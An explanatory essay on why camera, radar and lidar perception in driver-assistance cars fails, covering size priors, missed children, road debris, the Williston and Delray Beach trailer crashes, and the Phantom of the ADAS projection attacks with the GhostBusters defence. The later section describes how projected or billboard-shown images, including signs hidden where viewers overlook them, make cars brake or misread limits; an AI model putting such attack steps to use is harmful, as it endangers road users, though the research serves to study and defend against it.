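Replacing the predicted sizes with the true ones, without moving the boxes, recovered most of the lost performance. The detector had evidently found the cars in roughly the right places but drawn boxes of the wrong size. On KITTI, detectors trained on other datasets did about as well as the one trained on KITTI when the predicted and true boxes had to overlap much less, which also suggests that the errors were mainly in size. Wang and colleagues also found that a detector trained on Waymo kept predicting boxes close to Waymo's car sizes when tested on smaller German cars.

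Lidar limits the harm because it measures the distance to the visible side of the car, whatever size the network predicts. A camera-based detector that derives distance from height lacks this protection. If it learned from cars 1.8 metres tall and applies that height to a car 1.5 metres tall and 60 metres away, it estimates the distance as 72 metres. If it instead assumes a height of 1.5 metres for a pickup 1.8 metres tall at the same distance, it estimates 50 metres, which is the safer mistake but could cause needless braking. These two figures follow from the formula, while the experiment supports only the claim that networks carry size priors from one country to another.

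Rescaling the training cars requires only average car dimensions, which Wang and colleagues suggest taking from vehicle registries or sales data. Because this corrects only the average size, it does little for a vehicle that is unusual everywhere.

### Children

*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) concluded that pedestrian detectors do clearly worse on children. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this on a larger scale in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, using eight published detectors and 8,311 street images from four collections. Two annotators labelled people as adults or children, including only those who were at least 50 pixels tall and barely obscured. A person counted as detected if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes exceeded 50%.

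On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of the children and 23.8% of the adults. The better detectors missed fewer of both, but the relative gap between children and adults was wider. Faster R-CNN missed 26.1% of the children, five times its 5.2% miss rate for adults. Miss rates were significantly higher for children in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and collection. At night the average miss rates rose to 63.2% for children and 37.7% for adults, though the main night collection contains only 68 children.

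Li and colleagues suggest that children are harder to detect because they fill fewer pixels. In their data, both children and undetected pedestrians tended to have small bounding boxes. But size in pixels can't be taken as the full explanation until someone compares children and adults who appear equally tall. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 1.1-metre child at 20 metres and a 1.7-metre adult at 31 metres are both about 55 pixels tall. If size in pixels were the only cause, a detector would miss the two equally often, and children would only need to be closer than adults to be detected. If detectors also learn adult proportions, the child would be harder to detect even at the same height in the image. Detectors could learn adult proportions if the training data contained few children. Children account for 591 of the 20,115 age labels in the test images, about 3%, and street recordings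 used for training probably contain similarly few.

All eight detectors are CNNs that received single images, so their miss rates do not apply directly to a current car that tracks objects across frames. Newer detectors share a related weakness. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested five pedestrian detectors and three versions of YOLOv12, a recent general-purpose detector. Hiding lower-body joints reduced detection more than hiding joints in the upper body or head. The study did not compare children with adults, but parked cars often hide the legs of a child stepping out between them. The point where the child touches the ground is then hidden too, which leaves apparent size as the main cue to distance.

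### Small obstacles without a class

A lost pallet or piece of metal on the road is a harder problem because most detectors have no class for it. Researchers address this with anomaly segmentation, in which a network scores every pixel by how poorly it fits the known classes, such as road, car or vegetation.

Two benchmarks contain images of small obstacles on real roads. Lost and Found has 1,203 test images. SegmentMeIfYouCan has one track for unfamiliar objects anywhere in the scene, many of them large, and another for obstacles on the road. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, the images in the obstacle track come from Germany and Switzerland and show 31 types of object in 12 combinations of road, light and weather. All 31 types share the label "obstacle". An average obstacle fills about 0.1% of the image, or a square 45 pixels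 wide.

PixOOD is a leading method for flagging objects that a network has never seen. It divides the image into patches and describes each one with DINOv2, the general-purpose transformer that many depth models also use. It stores 1,000 typical patch descriptions from ordinary street scenes for each of 19 classes, and gives a new patch a high anomaly score if it fits none of them. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (de Martino, Aromolo et al., 2026) reports that PixOOD ranked first on the Lost and Found benchmark when the paper was written, and presents a faster version built around the smallest DINOv2 model.

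*LARAD* (2026) presents a method that does better on large, conspicuous anomalies but worse on small obstacles. The comparison uses the Fishyscapes benchmark, which includes images from Lost and Found.

| Test | Method | AP |
|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, unfamiliar objects anywhere | *LARAD* | 96.6 |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | *LARAD* | 77.8 |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | PixOOD | 93.6 |
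| Lost and Found, road area only | Small PixOOD (de Martino and colleagues) | 87.5 |
| Lost and Found, whole image | Small PixOOD (de Martino and colleagues) | 0.2 |

The last two rows come from the same network and images. The usual scoring ignores everything outside the road and pavement. When de Martino and colleagues scored the whole image, false alarms on buildings, trees and other surroundings swamped the obstacles. Obstacles make up about 0.12% of the pixels, so random scoring would give an AP of about 0.1. A car using this method would first have to locate the road, and an error in doing so could hide an obstacle or bring back the false alarms.

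False alarms remain a problem on the road too. With the threshold set low enough to catch 95% of obstacle pixels, the small PixOOD wrongly flags 1.8% of the other pixels in the road area. That area covers roughly 15% of a 2-million-pixel image, so the model wrongly flags almost 6,000 pixels per image, more than twice the number it flags correctly. A higher threshold would remove many of these false alarms but miss more of the obstacle.

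*SAFe* (Delić, Runtas et al., 2026) claims the best result so far on SegmentMeIfYouCan's obstacle track. Like many depth models, its method adds a CNN to a transformer to preserve local detail. A second model then groups the obstacle scores into whole objects, and the software lowers the score of anything this model identifies as road, pavement, terrain, vegetation or sky. This suppresses false alarms, such as a drawing on the asphalt, but it might also suppress a real obstacle that closely resembles the road.

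Pixel scores favour large objects, so the benchmark also has scores that count whole obstacles regardless of size. The method in *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reaches between 61.2 and 73.4 on the three such scores for the obstacle track. By these scores, detecting small obstacles is far from a solved problem. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) filters detections according to where the road lies, which improves AP on the same track by 4.7 points over an earlier method without retraining the network.

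De Martino and colleagues ran their version at 75 images per second, well above their target of 25, on a computer small enough for a vehicle. To reach that speed, they shrank the images to 640 pixels wide, while the accuracy figures above come from images 2,048 pixels wide. An obstacle 20 pixels tall at full size would be about 6 pixels tall after shrinking.

### A metal ramp on the motorway

In September 2025, two Tesla enthusiasts set out to cross the United States in a Model Y using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's most advanced driver assistance system. InsideEVs reports that they crashed about 60 miles after leaving San Diego. According to CleanTechnica's *Coast-to-Coast Tesla Full Self-Driving Trip Comes With $22,000 Bill After 60 Miles* (2025), the system was active and the car was travelling at 75 mph when it hit what was apparently a metal ramp.

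The evidence is the travellers' own video, which several motoring outlets describe in the same way. Carscoops reports that the object was visible for about eight seconds, in which a car at 75 mph travels almost 270 metres. Electrek writes that the passenger noticed the object well ahead, but the driver put his hands on the wheel only at the last second. The driver remained responsible, and he had time to steer around it.

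The task was harder for a camera than those eight seconds suggest. If the ramp was 20 centimetres high, a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels would show it 2 pixels tall at 100 metres, three seconds before impact. Hard braking from 75 mph takes about 80 metres, so to stop in time, the system would have had to react when the ramp was roughly 2 pixels tall in the image. Changing lanes would have left a little more time.

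Nobody outside Tesla can tell from the video whether the network missed the ramp or detected it and treated it as something the car could drive over. Jalopnik reports that the car-testing company Edmunds had a similar experience when its 2026 Model Y did not avoid debris in the road and the tester had to steer around it. By contrast, Tesla's *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026) describes an owner's later drive of more than 2,700 miles from California to South Carolina without interventions. That trip is evidence of reliability in ordinary traffic, but it is evidence about debris only if there was some in the car's path, and Tesla does not mention any.

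### The tail of a parked jet

A large object can be as hard to perceive as a small one if its shape is unusual. In April 2022 a driverless Tesla drove slowly into a Cirrus Vision Jet at Felts Field, an airport in Spokane, Washington. The Verge's *A Tesla vehicle using ‘Smart Summon’ appears to crash...* (2022) describes a video in which the car pushes the aircraft across the tarmac. The person who posted the video said the owner had used Smart Summon, but The Verge could not get a comment from the poster or the airport. Smart Summon lets owners move the car remotely at low speed with an app (Hope, 2022, *Tesla Hits Parked Jet, Spins It Around*).

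In Motor Trend's account of the collision, quoted by Boing Boing (2022), the car drove under the jet's tail and struck it with its windshield and roof. One possible cause is that the jet touches the ground at its wheels, well forward of the tail, which leaves the tarmac under the tail clear. Software that locates obstacles by where they meet the ground could therefore find a clear path. The ultrasonic sensors that Teslas still carried at the time might also have missed the tail, because they sit in the bumpers and the space at that height was empty.

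This explanation fits the geometry, but no investigation has confirmed it. The system may instead have failed to recognise an aircraft at all, or detected the tail and still planned a path through it.

### The bus that Cruise's car had already detected

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Autoblog (2023) gives the car's speed as about 10 mph. Nobody was hurt. Cruise's cars carried lidar as well as cameras, so the limits of judging distance from images cannot explain the collision.

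Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US road safety agency NHTSA, describes a prediction failure involving an articulated bus. The software first detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out of a stop. As the bus moved into the lane, its rear section hid the front one. When the bus slowed, the software calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward and would pull the rear section along with it, so the car began to brake too late.

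The shape of the bus contributed, because it had a separate front section that the software could lose sight of. But the report does not suggest that the bus was unfamiliar to the network or that the software misjudged its distance. The rear section was in view throughout, but the software gave more weight to its estimate of how the bus should be moving than to how the visible section was moving.

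Cruise traced the fault to a software release of 12 January, installed a correction on all affected vehicles two days after the crash and recalled the software in 300 vehicles. This account comes from Cruise's own filing, though the company names a specific fault and admits responsibility in it. CBS News' *GM Cruise recalls 300 robotaxis after crash involving bus* relies on the same filing.

### Do class-free maps solve the problem?

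One reply to these cases is that a car can detect an obstacle without identifying it. An occupancy network, such as Tesla's from 2022, only marks which small blocks of the surrounding space are filled, so it needs neither a class for ramps nor an assumed ramp height.

The experiment with German and American cars partly supports this. The lidar detectors located unfamiliar cars well but made errors when fitting boxes to them, a step that a map of filled space omits. The anomaly benchmarks also show that a camera network can flag many obstacles it was never trained on, at least within the road area. A three-dimensional map can also represent the free space under a jet's tail, which a single ground contact point cannot. Such a map might have helped with the bus too, because updating it from the visible rear section would have shown the bus slowing down.

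However, a network without classes still learns from examples what filled space looks like. MonoDepth had no classes either, yet it missed the pasted fridge. DPT, trained on far more varied images, detected it, so broader training data may matter more than dropping the classes. A camera-based map also infers distance from the same cues as any other camera system. Small objects remain difficult too. If the blocks were 40 centimetres high, a 20-centimetre ramp would fill only half of one, and the network would have to decide from a few pixels whether to mark it.

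The crash into the ramp happened three years after Tesla introduced its occupancy network, so having such a network was evidently not enough to prevent it. The network may have left the ramp off its map, in which case it needs better training or a sharper image, or the ramp may have been on the map, in which case the fault lies with the planner that drove over it. Only the car's internal records could show which happened.

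## Crashes into pale trailers across the road

In 2016 and 2019, two Teslas on Autopilot drove under the sides of semitrailers crossing highways in Florida, and both crashes were fatal. Autopilot is a driver assistance system that combines adaptive cruise control with automatic lane steering. Investigators obtained the car's internal records after each crash. Tesla described the first crash as a case of natural camouflage, with a white trailer in front of a bright sky. The official investigations put far more weight on what Autopilot was designed to detect and on the driver's inattention.

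### Williston, May 2016

At 4:36 p.m. on 7 May 2016, a Model S was heading east near Williston at 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit, when an oncoming truck turned left across its lanes. The car hit the right side of the semitrailer and went underneath. The impact sheared off the roof and killed the driver.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). The weather was clear, and the sun was high in the sky behind the car. A motorist who had been following the truck said that nothing blocked the view and that glare was not a problem. The road sloped gently down to the intersection from a crest 345 metres away, so the two drivers had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), which closed a separate investigation by the road safety agency NHTSA,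 estimates that the truck should have been visible to the Tesla driver for at least seven seconds. The car covered about 230 metres in that time, and hard braking could have stopped it from 74 mph in about 80 metres.

Neither the driver nor the car braked. The driver's last action was to raise the cruising speed to 74 mph, 1 minute 51 seconds before the impact. Collision warning and automatic emergency braking were switched on, but the car's data contained no sign that it had detected the truck as a moving hazard or a stationary object. Investigators recovered images from the car's memory card, but none related to the crash, so nobody can check how the trailer appeared on camera.

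Autopilot had been active for 37 minutes of the trip and had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The NTSB could not determine why he was inattentive. Fortune (2016) mentioned early evidence that he might have been watching a film. Investigators found no evidence that any of his devices was in use, though damage made the results for his phone and one laptop inconclusive.

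The NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It said Autopilot's design contributed by letting the car driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla advised against.

### Delray Beach, March 2019

Nearly three years later, a Model 3 driver died at Delray Beach when the car struck a semitrailer in much the same way. The truck had slowed at a stop sign without fully stopping and was crossing the highway at about 11 mph. The car hit the trailer just behind its midpoint, lost its roof and coasted for another 500 metres.

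The table compares the two crashes, using the Williston report and the NTSB's January 2020 report, *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*.

| | Williston | Delray Beach |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 2015 Model S | 2018 Model 3 |
| Speed and limit | 74 mph, limit 65 | 69 mph, limit 55 |
| Light | Clear afternoon, sun high behind the car | Clear, 27 minutes before sunrise |
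| Automatic steering on before impact | About 6 minutes | 10 seconds |
| Driver | No input for 1 minute 51 seconds | No force on the wheel for 7.7 seconds |
| Camera | No recorded detection of the truck | No consistent detection or tracking of the truck |
| Radar | No recorded detection of the truck | No match with the camera at any time |
| Braking | None | None |

In the Delray Beach crash, the car also had little time to stop once the truck blocked the lane. The car hit the truck about 13 metres behind the truck's front end. If the truck was moving at a steady 11 mph, its front would have entered the car's path about 2.6 seconds before the crash, when the car was 80 metres away. Hard braking from 69 mph takes almost 70 metres. To stop in time, the system would have had to react within about half a second or predict from the truck's movement that it was about to cross.

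The NTSB again cited the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention. The contributing factors now included Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for and NHTSA's failure to develop a way to check that manufacturers imposed such limits.

### The white trailer and the bright sky

Tesla explained the Williston crash in a post on 30 June 2016, which WRAL TechWire reprinted in full. Tesla wrote that both the driver and Autopilot had missed the trailer because its white side stood "against a brightly lit sky". It attributed the car's passing underneath to the trailer's high ride height and its position across the road.

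Low contrast can hide an object from a neural network. For example, a 3 × 3 filter that detects horizontal edges can have weights of −1 in the top row, 0 in the middle and +1 at the bottom. If the sky has a brightness of 230 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 and a white trailer has 240, the filter gives 3 × (240 − 230) = 30 at the trailer's upper edge. A dark trailer with a brightness of 60 gives −510, a response 17 times as strong. A network can learn to use weak edges, but it also has to ignore the equally faint edges of clouds and haze. If the camera's exposure is set for a darker road, sky and trailer may both reach 255, and the edge disappears from the recording.

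The filters have nothing to respond to in the middle of a blank panel either. At 50 metres, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 16-metre trailer is 320 pixels wide, and most of its image is featureless. The filters can respond only to the panel's edges, the wheels and the tractor.

Some of the record fits this account. The day was clear and the afternoon sun was behind the car, so it would have lit the side of the trailer facing the car and made a white panel look bright. But this also means the camera was not facing glare.

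The slope of the road makes the sky less important than Tesla's post suggests. The NTSB gives a gradient of about 2.15%, which continued for 100 metres beyond the intersection before the road levelled out. For a camera 1.4 metres above the road and 100 metres uphill from the trailer, the horizon would cross the trailer at a height of

1.4 + 100 × 0.0215 ≈ 3.6 m

above the road. Large American trailers are about 4.1 metres tall, so only the top half metre would have been above the horizon, with road, grass or trees behind the rest. At 50 metres the horizon would cross at about 2.5 metres, leaving roughly half of the side above it. The calculation assumes an even slope, but it suggests that the sky was behind most of the trailer only in the last second and a half.

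There is no evidence that the trailer's white colour also hid it from the driver. The truck was in view for at least seven seconds, but the NTSB concluded that he was not attending to the road, so the crash does not show whether an attentive driver would have missed the trailer.

The Delray Beach crash is stronger evidence that these crashes can happen without a bright sky, because it happened before dawn. Darkness can also reduce contrast, but the trailer had red-and-white reflective tape along its lower edge, and the truck is visible in video from the Tesla's forward camera. The failure was therefore in how the software processed the image.

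### A camera trained on the backs of vehicles

NHTSA's closing report explains the missed detection at Williston without mentioning the colour of the trailer or the brightness of the sky. The Model S used Mobileye's EyeQ3 chip, whose software classified vehicles using a large set of rear-view images. The side of a tractor-trailer was not a "true" target in that set. It was also about six times as wide as a truck's rear, so a size prior learned from rear views would not have fitted it. Tesla's emergency braking required the camera and radar to agree, and NHTSA found that both were designed for collisions with the back of another vehicle.

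NHTSA tested a 2015 Model S and a 2015 Mercedes C300 on a track. Both cars avoided a collision in most rear-end scenarios, but neither responded effectively when a realistic dummy vehicle crossed their path or turned left in front of them. The failure can therefore happen without a white trailer or a bright sky, and it is not unique to Tesla. NHTSA also asked a dozen carmakers and several major suppliers, and none said that their emergency braking up to the 2016 model year was designed for crossing traffic.

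Engineers already knew about the problem in 2011, when an industry project sponsored by NHTSA reported its tests of automatic braking with crossing targets. The systems usually recognised the targets very late or not at all, partly because the targets were in view only briefly. The project also warned that braking for crossing vehicles could increase false activations, since most of these vehicles clear the lane before the car arrives.

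The NTSB similarly concluded that the system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck". Low contrast could still have played a part. With cruise control on, the car could also brake for an object in its path that the camera detected but could not classify as a vehicle, if the radar detected it too. The car might therefore have braked for a clearly visible trailer but not for one that blended into its background. Nobody has published a test of the same car with a white and a dark trailer, which would show how much the colour mattered.

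The trailer's height above the road may have added to the difficulty. At Delray Beach the lower edge was 3.6 feet, or 1.1 metres, above the road. If software treated that edge as the ground contact point, a camera at 1.4 metres would place a trailer 50 metres away at

50 × 1.4 / (1.4 − 1.1) ≈ 230 m

The truck's wheels touched the road near its two ends, but the car was heading for the gap between them, where the camera could see open road. The geometry was the same as with Volvo's kangaroos, though neither investigation examined whether Tesla's software made the same mistake as Volvo's.

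NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect, partly because braking for crossing traffic was outside the system's expected capabilities. The NTSB asked manufacturers to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for, and asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify this. NHTSA replied that it had no current plans to develop one, but would act if it found a defect.

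After the Delray Beach crash, Tesla told the NTSB that its collision warning and emergency braking were still not designed to activate for crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high speeds. NHTSA tested collision warnings at speeds of up to 45 mph, and the NTSB noted that manufacturers designed and tested these systems for vehicles travelling along the same path. A car could therefore do well in the official tests without having to detect a crossing truck while travelling at highway speed.

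### Why the radar did not stop the cars

A trailer that is hard to see in a camera image should still reflect radar waves, and both Teslas carried a forward radar. But a car brakes for a strong echo only if its software also classifies the source as something in the car's path.

Radar measures an object's closing speed from the change in frequency of its echo. Subtracting the car's own speed gives the object's speed over the ground, which is zero for signs, guardrails, bridges and parked cars. A moving car constantly receives echoes from these stationary objects, so designers of cruise control have commonly discarded such echoes or given them little weight. Vehicles moving ahead in the same direction are easy to distinguish from them.

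A crossing truck moves, but mostly sideways, and the radar measures only movement towards or away from the sensor. The truck at Delray Beach was travelling at 11 mph, or 4.9 metres per second. For a part of it 80 metres ahead and 5 metres to the side, the speed along the radar's line of sight is only

4.9 × 5 / 80 ≈ 0.3 m/s

When a truck crosses directly ahead, its own motion has no component toward or away from the radar, so the radar can hardly distinguish it from a stationary object. NHTSA makes the same point about the Williston crash, where the radar was designed for vehicles moving in the same direction as the Tesla and the trailer was not.

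The trailer's height creates a second problem. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on the day of the company's statement that the radar "tunes out what looks like an overhead road sign" to avoid false braking. The Peak's *Fatal Tesla Autopilot Crash in US* quotes the post and links it to the trailer's ride height. A trailer side and a sign are both broad metal surfaces with open space beneath them. If the centre of a sign is 6 metres above the road and the centre of a trailer's side is 2.6 metres above it, the 3.4-metre difference is an angle of only about 2 degrees at 100 metres. Car radars of the period measured height poorly or not at all, and a change in the road's slope could hide a difference that small.

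Tesla gave more detail in September 2016, in a post reproduced in Electrek's *Tesla releases the details of its new radar processing technology*. When a car approaches a sign on a rise, or a bridge where the road dips, the radar data often look like a collision course. By the time the car is close enough to tell the difference, it is too late to brake. Concave metal objects also cause false alarms, and the bottom of a discarded drinks can may look like a large obstacle.

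Musk's explanation is plausible, but the crash data do not confirm it. A log could lack any detection either because the software filtered out the radar echo or because the radar never registered the echo as an object.

Requiring the camera and radar to agree reduces false alarms but increases missed detections. If each sensor detects 90% of real obstacles and raises a false alarm in 1% of harmless situations, and their errors are independent, both will detect 81% of the obstacles and both will raise a false alarm in 0.01% of the harmless situations. But the errors are not independent when a trailer is across the road. Both sensors are likely to fail at once, because the camera captures an unfamiliar side view and the radar receives an echo that resembles a sign's.

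Tesla's September 2016 update was meant to let the radar trigger braking without confirmation from the camera. The software would combine radar snapshots, taken every tenth of a second, into a three-dimensional picture. The cars would also record the positions of signs, bridges and other stationary objects. If several cars drove safely past an object, the system would list it as harmless. For anything else, the cars would at first brake only gently, then harder as the system's confidence grew, reaching full force at about 99.99% certainty of a collision.

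In principle this addresses the problem at Williston, because a truck crossing an intersection would not be on a list of permanent objects. But in 2019 Tesla told the NTSB that emergency braking still required agreement between radar and camera. It is unclear whether Tesla ever fully introduced braking on radar alone, or had withdrawn it by then. At Delray Beach, the radar did not make up for the camera's failure to track the truck.

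### The overturned truck in Taiwan

On 1 June 2020, a Tesla Model 3 in Taiwan drove into the roof of a white delivery truck lying on its side across National Highway 1. According to Taiwan News' *Video shows Tesla on autopilot slam into truck on Taiwan highway* (2020), the truck had overturned at 6:35 a.m., and the Tesla barely missed a pedestrian before hitting the truck. Fox News' *Tesla smashes into overturned truck while on Autopilot, report says* (2020) describes traffic-camera footage in which another vehicle slows and drives around the truck before the Tesla arrives. Nobody was seriously hurt.

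The driver told the highway police that Autopilot was on and that he was travelling at about 110 km/h, according to Taiwan English News' *Tesla on autopilot crashes into overturned truck*. He said he braked as soon as he saw the truck, but too late. Police, quoted in Gizmodo's *Tesla Model 3 drives straight into overturned truck* (2020), said he "claimed" to have switched on the assistance system. CleanTechnica's *The Latest “My Tesla Ran Into A Really Big Truck While On Autopilot” Kerfuffle* (2020) noted at the time that nobody had analysed the car's recorded data. It was never officially established whether Autopilot was on or why the car failed to stop.

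If Autopilot was on, the crash narrows down the possible explanations. The truck was not crossing traffic, and its cargo box lay on the road, so there was no gap beneath it that could have made it look like an overhead sign. But the truck was stationary, which is enough for radar software to give its echo little weight. The camera faced the truck's large, blank white roof, which following traffic rarely sees. The morning was clear and sunny, according to a report in the AI Incident Database (2020), so the roof may have blended into a bright background. The unfamiliar view would explain a missed detection equally well, and the traffic-camera footage cannot distinguish between these explanations because it does not show what the Tesla's own cameras recorded.

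## Projected and displayed images taken for real objects

At Williston and Delray Beach, the cars failed to detect a real obstacle. Camera-based cars can also detect an object that isn't there. *Phantom of the ADAS*, a 2020 paper by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, demonstrated this with projectors and a screen. ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance systems, and a phantom is a picture without depth that such a system treats as a real object. An attacker doesn't need to know anything about the network or compute a special pattern, as in an adversarial attack, because an ordinary picture of a person, a car or a road sign is enough.

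The researchers tested two products. The Tesla Model X can steer and brake under Autopilot, and at the time it had radar and ultrasonic sensors as well as cameras. The Mobileye 630 is an add-on camera with a small display that warns the driver but does not control the car.

### Projected people, cars and lane lines

For the pedestrian test, the researchers closed a road and projected a human figure onto it. The Model X approached with its cruise control set to 18 mph, detected the figure as an obstacle and braked to 14 mph. *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a Wired article that Ben-Gurion University republished, says the team made a Tesla stop for a phantom pedestrian, but the researchers measured only a 4 mph slowdown in this test. The Model X also detected a projected picture of a car as a real car.

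*How a $300 projector can fool Tesla's Autopilot*, an Ars Technica article, describes a Model X swerving to follow projected lane lines until the driver braked and took over. An assistant held the projector because local rules did not allow drones near roads. The team used several projectors that cost $200 to $300, one of them only 100 lumens bright. Light that weak is visible on a road only in the dark, and the projections worked at night.

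Ars Technica judged the Tesla's response mostly reasonable because the driver noticed the swerve and corrected it. Tesla made a similar argument when it wrote to the researchers that Autopilot requires a fully attentive driver. Mirsky replied that people do not use it that way, and the Williston driver's inattention supports his point.

### What the Mobileye 630 accepted as a sign

In *Spoofing Mobileye 630’s Video Camera Using a Projector*, Nassi, Nassi and colleagues fitted a Mobileye 630 to a Renault Captur and drove at about 25 km/h towards a white screen showing a speed limit sign. They varied one property of the sign at a time. The device detected signs from about 5 to 16 metres away, but none less than 16 centimetres across.

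The sign-recognition system accepted every colour scheme tested, including black and white, but rejected all seven wrong outlines, such as a triangle, a star and an arrow. Of the impossible speed limits, it ignored 27, 43 and 150, but displayed 69 as 60, 71 as 70, 88 as 80, and both 180 and 190 as 110. A classifier with a fixed list of signs would behave this way, since it can only output a class it has learned or nothing.

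The device evidently did not check the sign's real size either. A 16-centimetre sign at 5 metres fills as much of the image as a 60-centimetre sign, a common size on European roads, at 19 metres.

In a final test, the car drove down a city street with a 30 km/h limit while a drone projected a 90 km/h sign onto a building. The Mobileye device displayed 90 km/h. It could not accelerate the car, but a system that sets cruising speed from signs might have done so.

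### How long a phantom has to last

The researchers also measured how briefly they could show a stop sign to the Model X. They placed a screen 2 metres in front of the car and used a projector that showed 24 frames per second, so one frame lasted about 42 milliseconds. In the first video the sign appeared for one frame in each second, in the next for two, and so on up to 24. They also varied when the sign appeared within each second, so that the result did not depend on its timing.

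The Model X detected every sign shown for longer than 416 ms, or ten frames. Videos with longer exposures contained fewer showings: 24 for a single frame, 15 for ten frames and one for a full second. The 416 ms is therefore an approximate threshold for reliable detection, and the car may still detect a shorter sign some of the time.

Accounts of the experiment disagree about how long a stop sign had to appear to stop the Tesla. The summary of *Phantom of the ADAS* says that a 125 ms stop sign in an advertisement was enough. Wired and Kaspersky's *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by “phantoms”* both give 125 ms for the Mobileye device and about 400 ms for the Tesla. The measurements on the Model X support Wired and Kaspersky, and the stop sign in the researchers' demonstration advertisement lasted 500 ms. The 125 ms figure for the Mobileye device also fits the separate projector test, in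 which 100 ms was enough for the Mobileye 630 and shorter exposures failed. At 60 km/h a car travels about 2 metres in 125 ms and almost 7 metres in 400 ms.

Researchers put a 42-inch television in the middle of a closed campus road to stand in for a digital billboard. It played a McDonald's advertisement with a stop sign in the upper left corner. A Model X with Tesla's newer HW3 hardware approached on Autopilot and stopped in the road. The researchers point out that many real billboards are connected to the internet, though they did not break into one. They also wrote an algorithm that places the sign in the part of the picture least likely to attract a viewer's attention.

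An image that lasts half a second can have a longer effect if the software remembers it. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested cars from four major brands and found that commercial sign readers commonly store a detected sign until the car has passed its position. This protects against losing sight of a real sign, but it makes a false one easier to plant. If the software has n chances to detect the sign and each produces a false detection with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one is

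1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Five independent chances of 50% each give a 97% probability of at least one success. Hiding a real sign would require all five to fail, which has a 3% probability.

### Why a flat picture passes

An object detector gives a high score to an image region that resembles its training examples, and a good picture of a stop sign has the same outline, letters and colours as a real one. The training images contain real objects but few or no projections labelled "not real", so training doesn't teach the network to tell the two apart. Faster R-CNN, for example, draws pedestrian boxes around people in advertisements.

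A car could compare the detection with other information, and for a projected person even simple geometry would help. Suppose a figure lies flat on the road from 10 to 13 metres ahead of a camera 1.4 metres high with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. Its feet are 140 pixels below the horizon and its head 108, so the figure is 32 pixels tall. The ground contact point gives a distance of 10 metres. Apparent size, with an adult height of 1.7 metres, gives

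1,000 × 1.7 / 32 ≈ 53 m

A real adult at 10 metres would be 170 pixels tall, with their head above the horizon, where nothing painted or projected on a flat road can appear. An attacker could stretch the picture or choose a child, but to resemble a 1.1-metre child at 10 metres, the projection would have to extend to 47 metres from the camera. The Model X braked anyway, so either it did not check whether the figure's size and position matched those of a real person at that distance, or it braked despite a mismatch.

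Geometry is less useful for signs, because real signs are flat too. A sign on a wall or screen is suspicious mainly because of its location. A detector can use the surroundings, but standard training does little to make it reject a well-drawn sign in an odd place.

The radar did not prevent the braking either. Nassi and his colleagues suspect a "better safe than sorry" policy, in which Tesla's software reacts to an obstacle even if only the camera detects it. Tesla has not confirmed this, but there are good reasons for such a policy. As the trailer crashes showed, radar software often discards echoes from stationary objects, so the road may not be clear even when the radar detects nothing. Radar also cannot read a stop sign. Nassi told Wired that a car that ignored anything its other sensors did not confirm would probably have some accidents.

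Charlie Miller, who led vehicle security at Cruise, told Wired that lidar would have defeated these attacks because it measures distance regardless of what a billboard shows. His argument is convincing for a person projected onto a road, where lidar would measure only flat asphalt. A sign shown on a billboard would be harder to rule out, because lidar would detect a solid surface where the camera detects the sign, and the software would still have to recognize that the surface is much larger than a sign. The researchers did not test a car with lidar, so Miller's claim is based on his knowledge of the systems he worked on.

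### GhostBusters

The researchers' proposed defence, GhostBusters, checks signs using only the camera. After a detector finds a sign, four small CNNs each examine a different property of it.

| Network | What it receives | What can reveal a phantom |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The surroundings, with the sign masked out | A place where signs do not normally stand |
| Surface | The sign itself, in colour | Bricks or leaves showing through |
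| Light | The highest of the three colour values at each pixel | Unusual brightness |
| Depth | The movement of each pixel between frames | No separation between sign and background |

Near objects move faster across the image than distant ones, and the depth network uses this difference. If a real sign 20 metres away and a wall 40 metres away both appear 150 pixels from the centre of the image, then when the car drives 1 metre forward, the sign moves outward by 7.9 pixels and the wall by 3.8. A sign projected onto the wall at that point moves with the wall, also by 3.8 pixels.

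A fifth network combines the results of the other four. It takes their internal features as input instead of their yes-or-no answers, which preserves more information from each. This step matters because at least one of the four disagrees with the others on 90% of images.

The researchers collected images of real signs on night drives through a city and images of phantoms that they projected onto nine surfaces. They trained GhostBusters on 20,432 of these images and tested it on 5,108 others. It caught 99.4% of the phantoms without rejecting a real sign, while a single CNN trained for the same task caught 97.6%. The phantoms deceived seven published sign detectors between 81.2% and 99.7% of the time without GhostBusters, and less than 1% of the time on average with it. Checking a sign took 1.2 ms on a desktop graphics card.

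The test produced no false alarms, but it was too small to rule out an error rate that would matter in daily driving. Even if all 5,108 test images had shown real signs, a true error rate of 1 in 1,700 could still have produced no errors. At that rate, a car that passes 200 signs a day would reject a real one about every eight or nine days, and if that sign were a stop sign, the car might drive through it.

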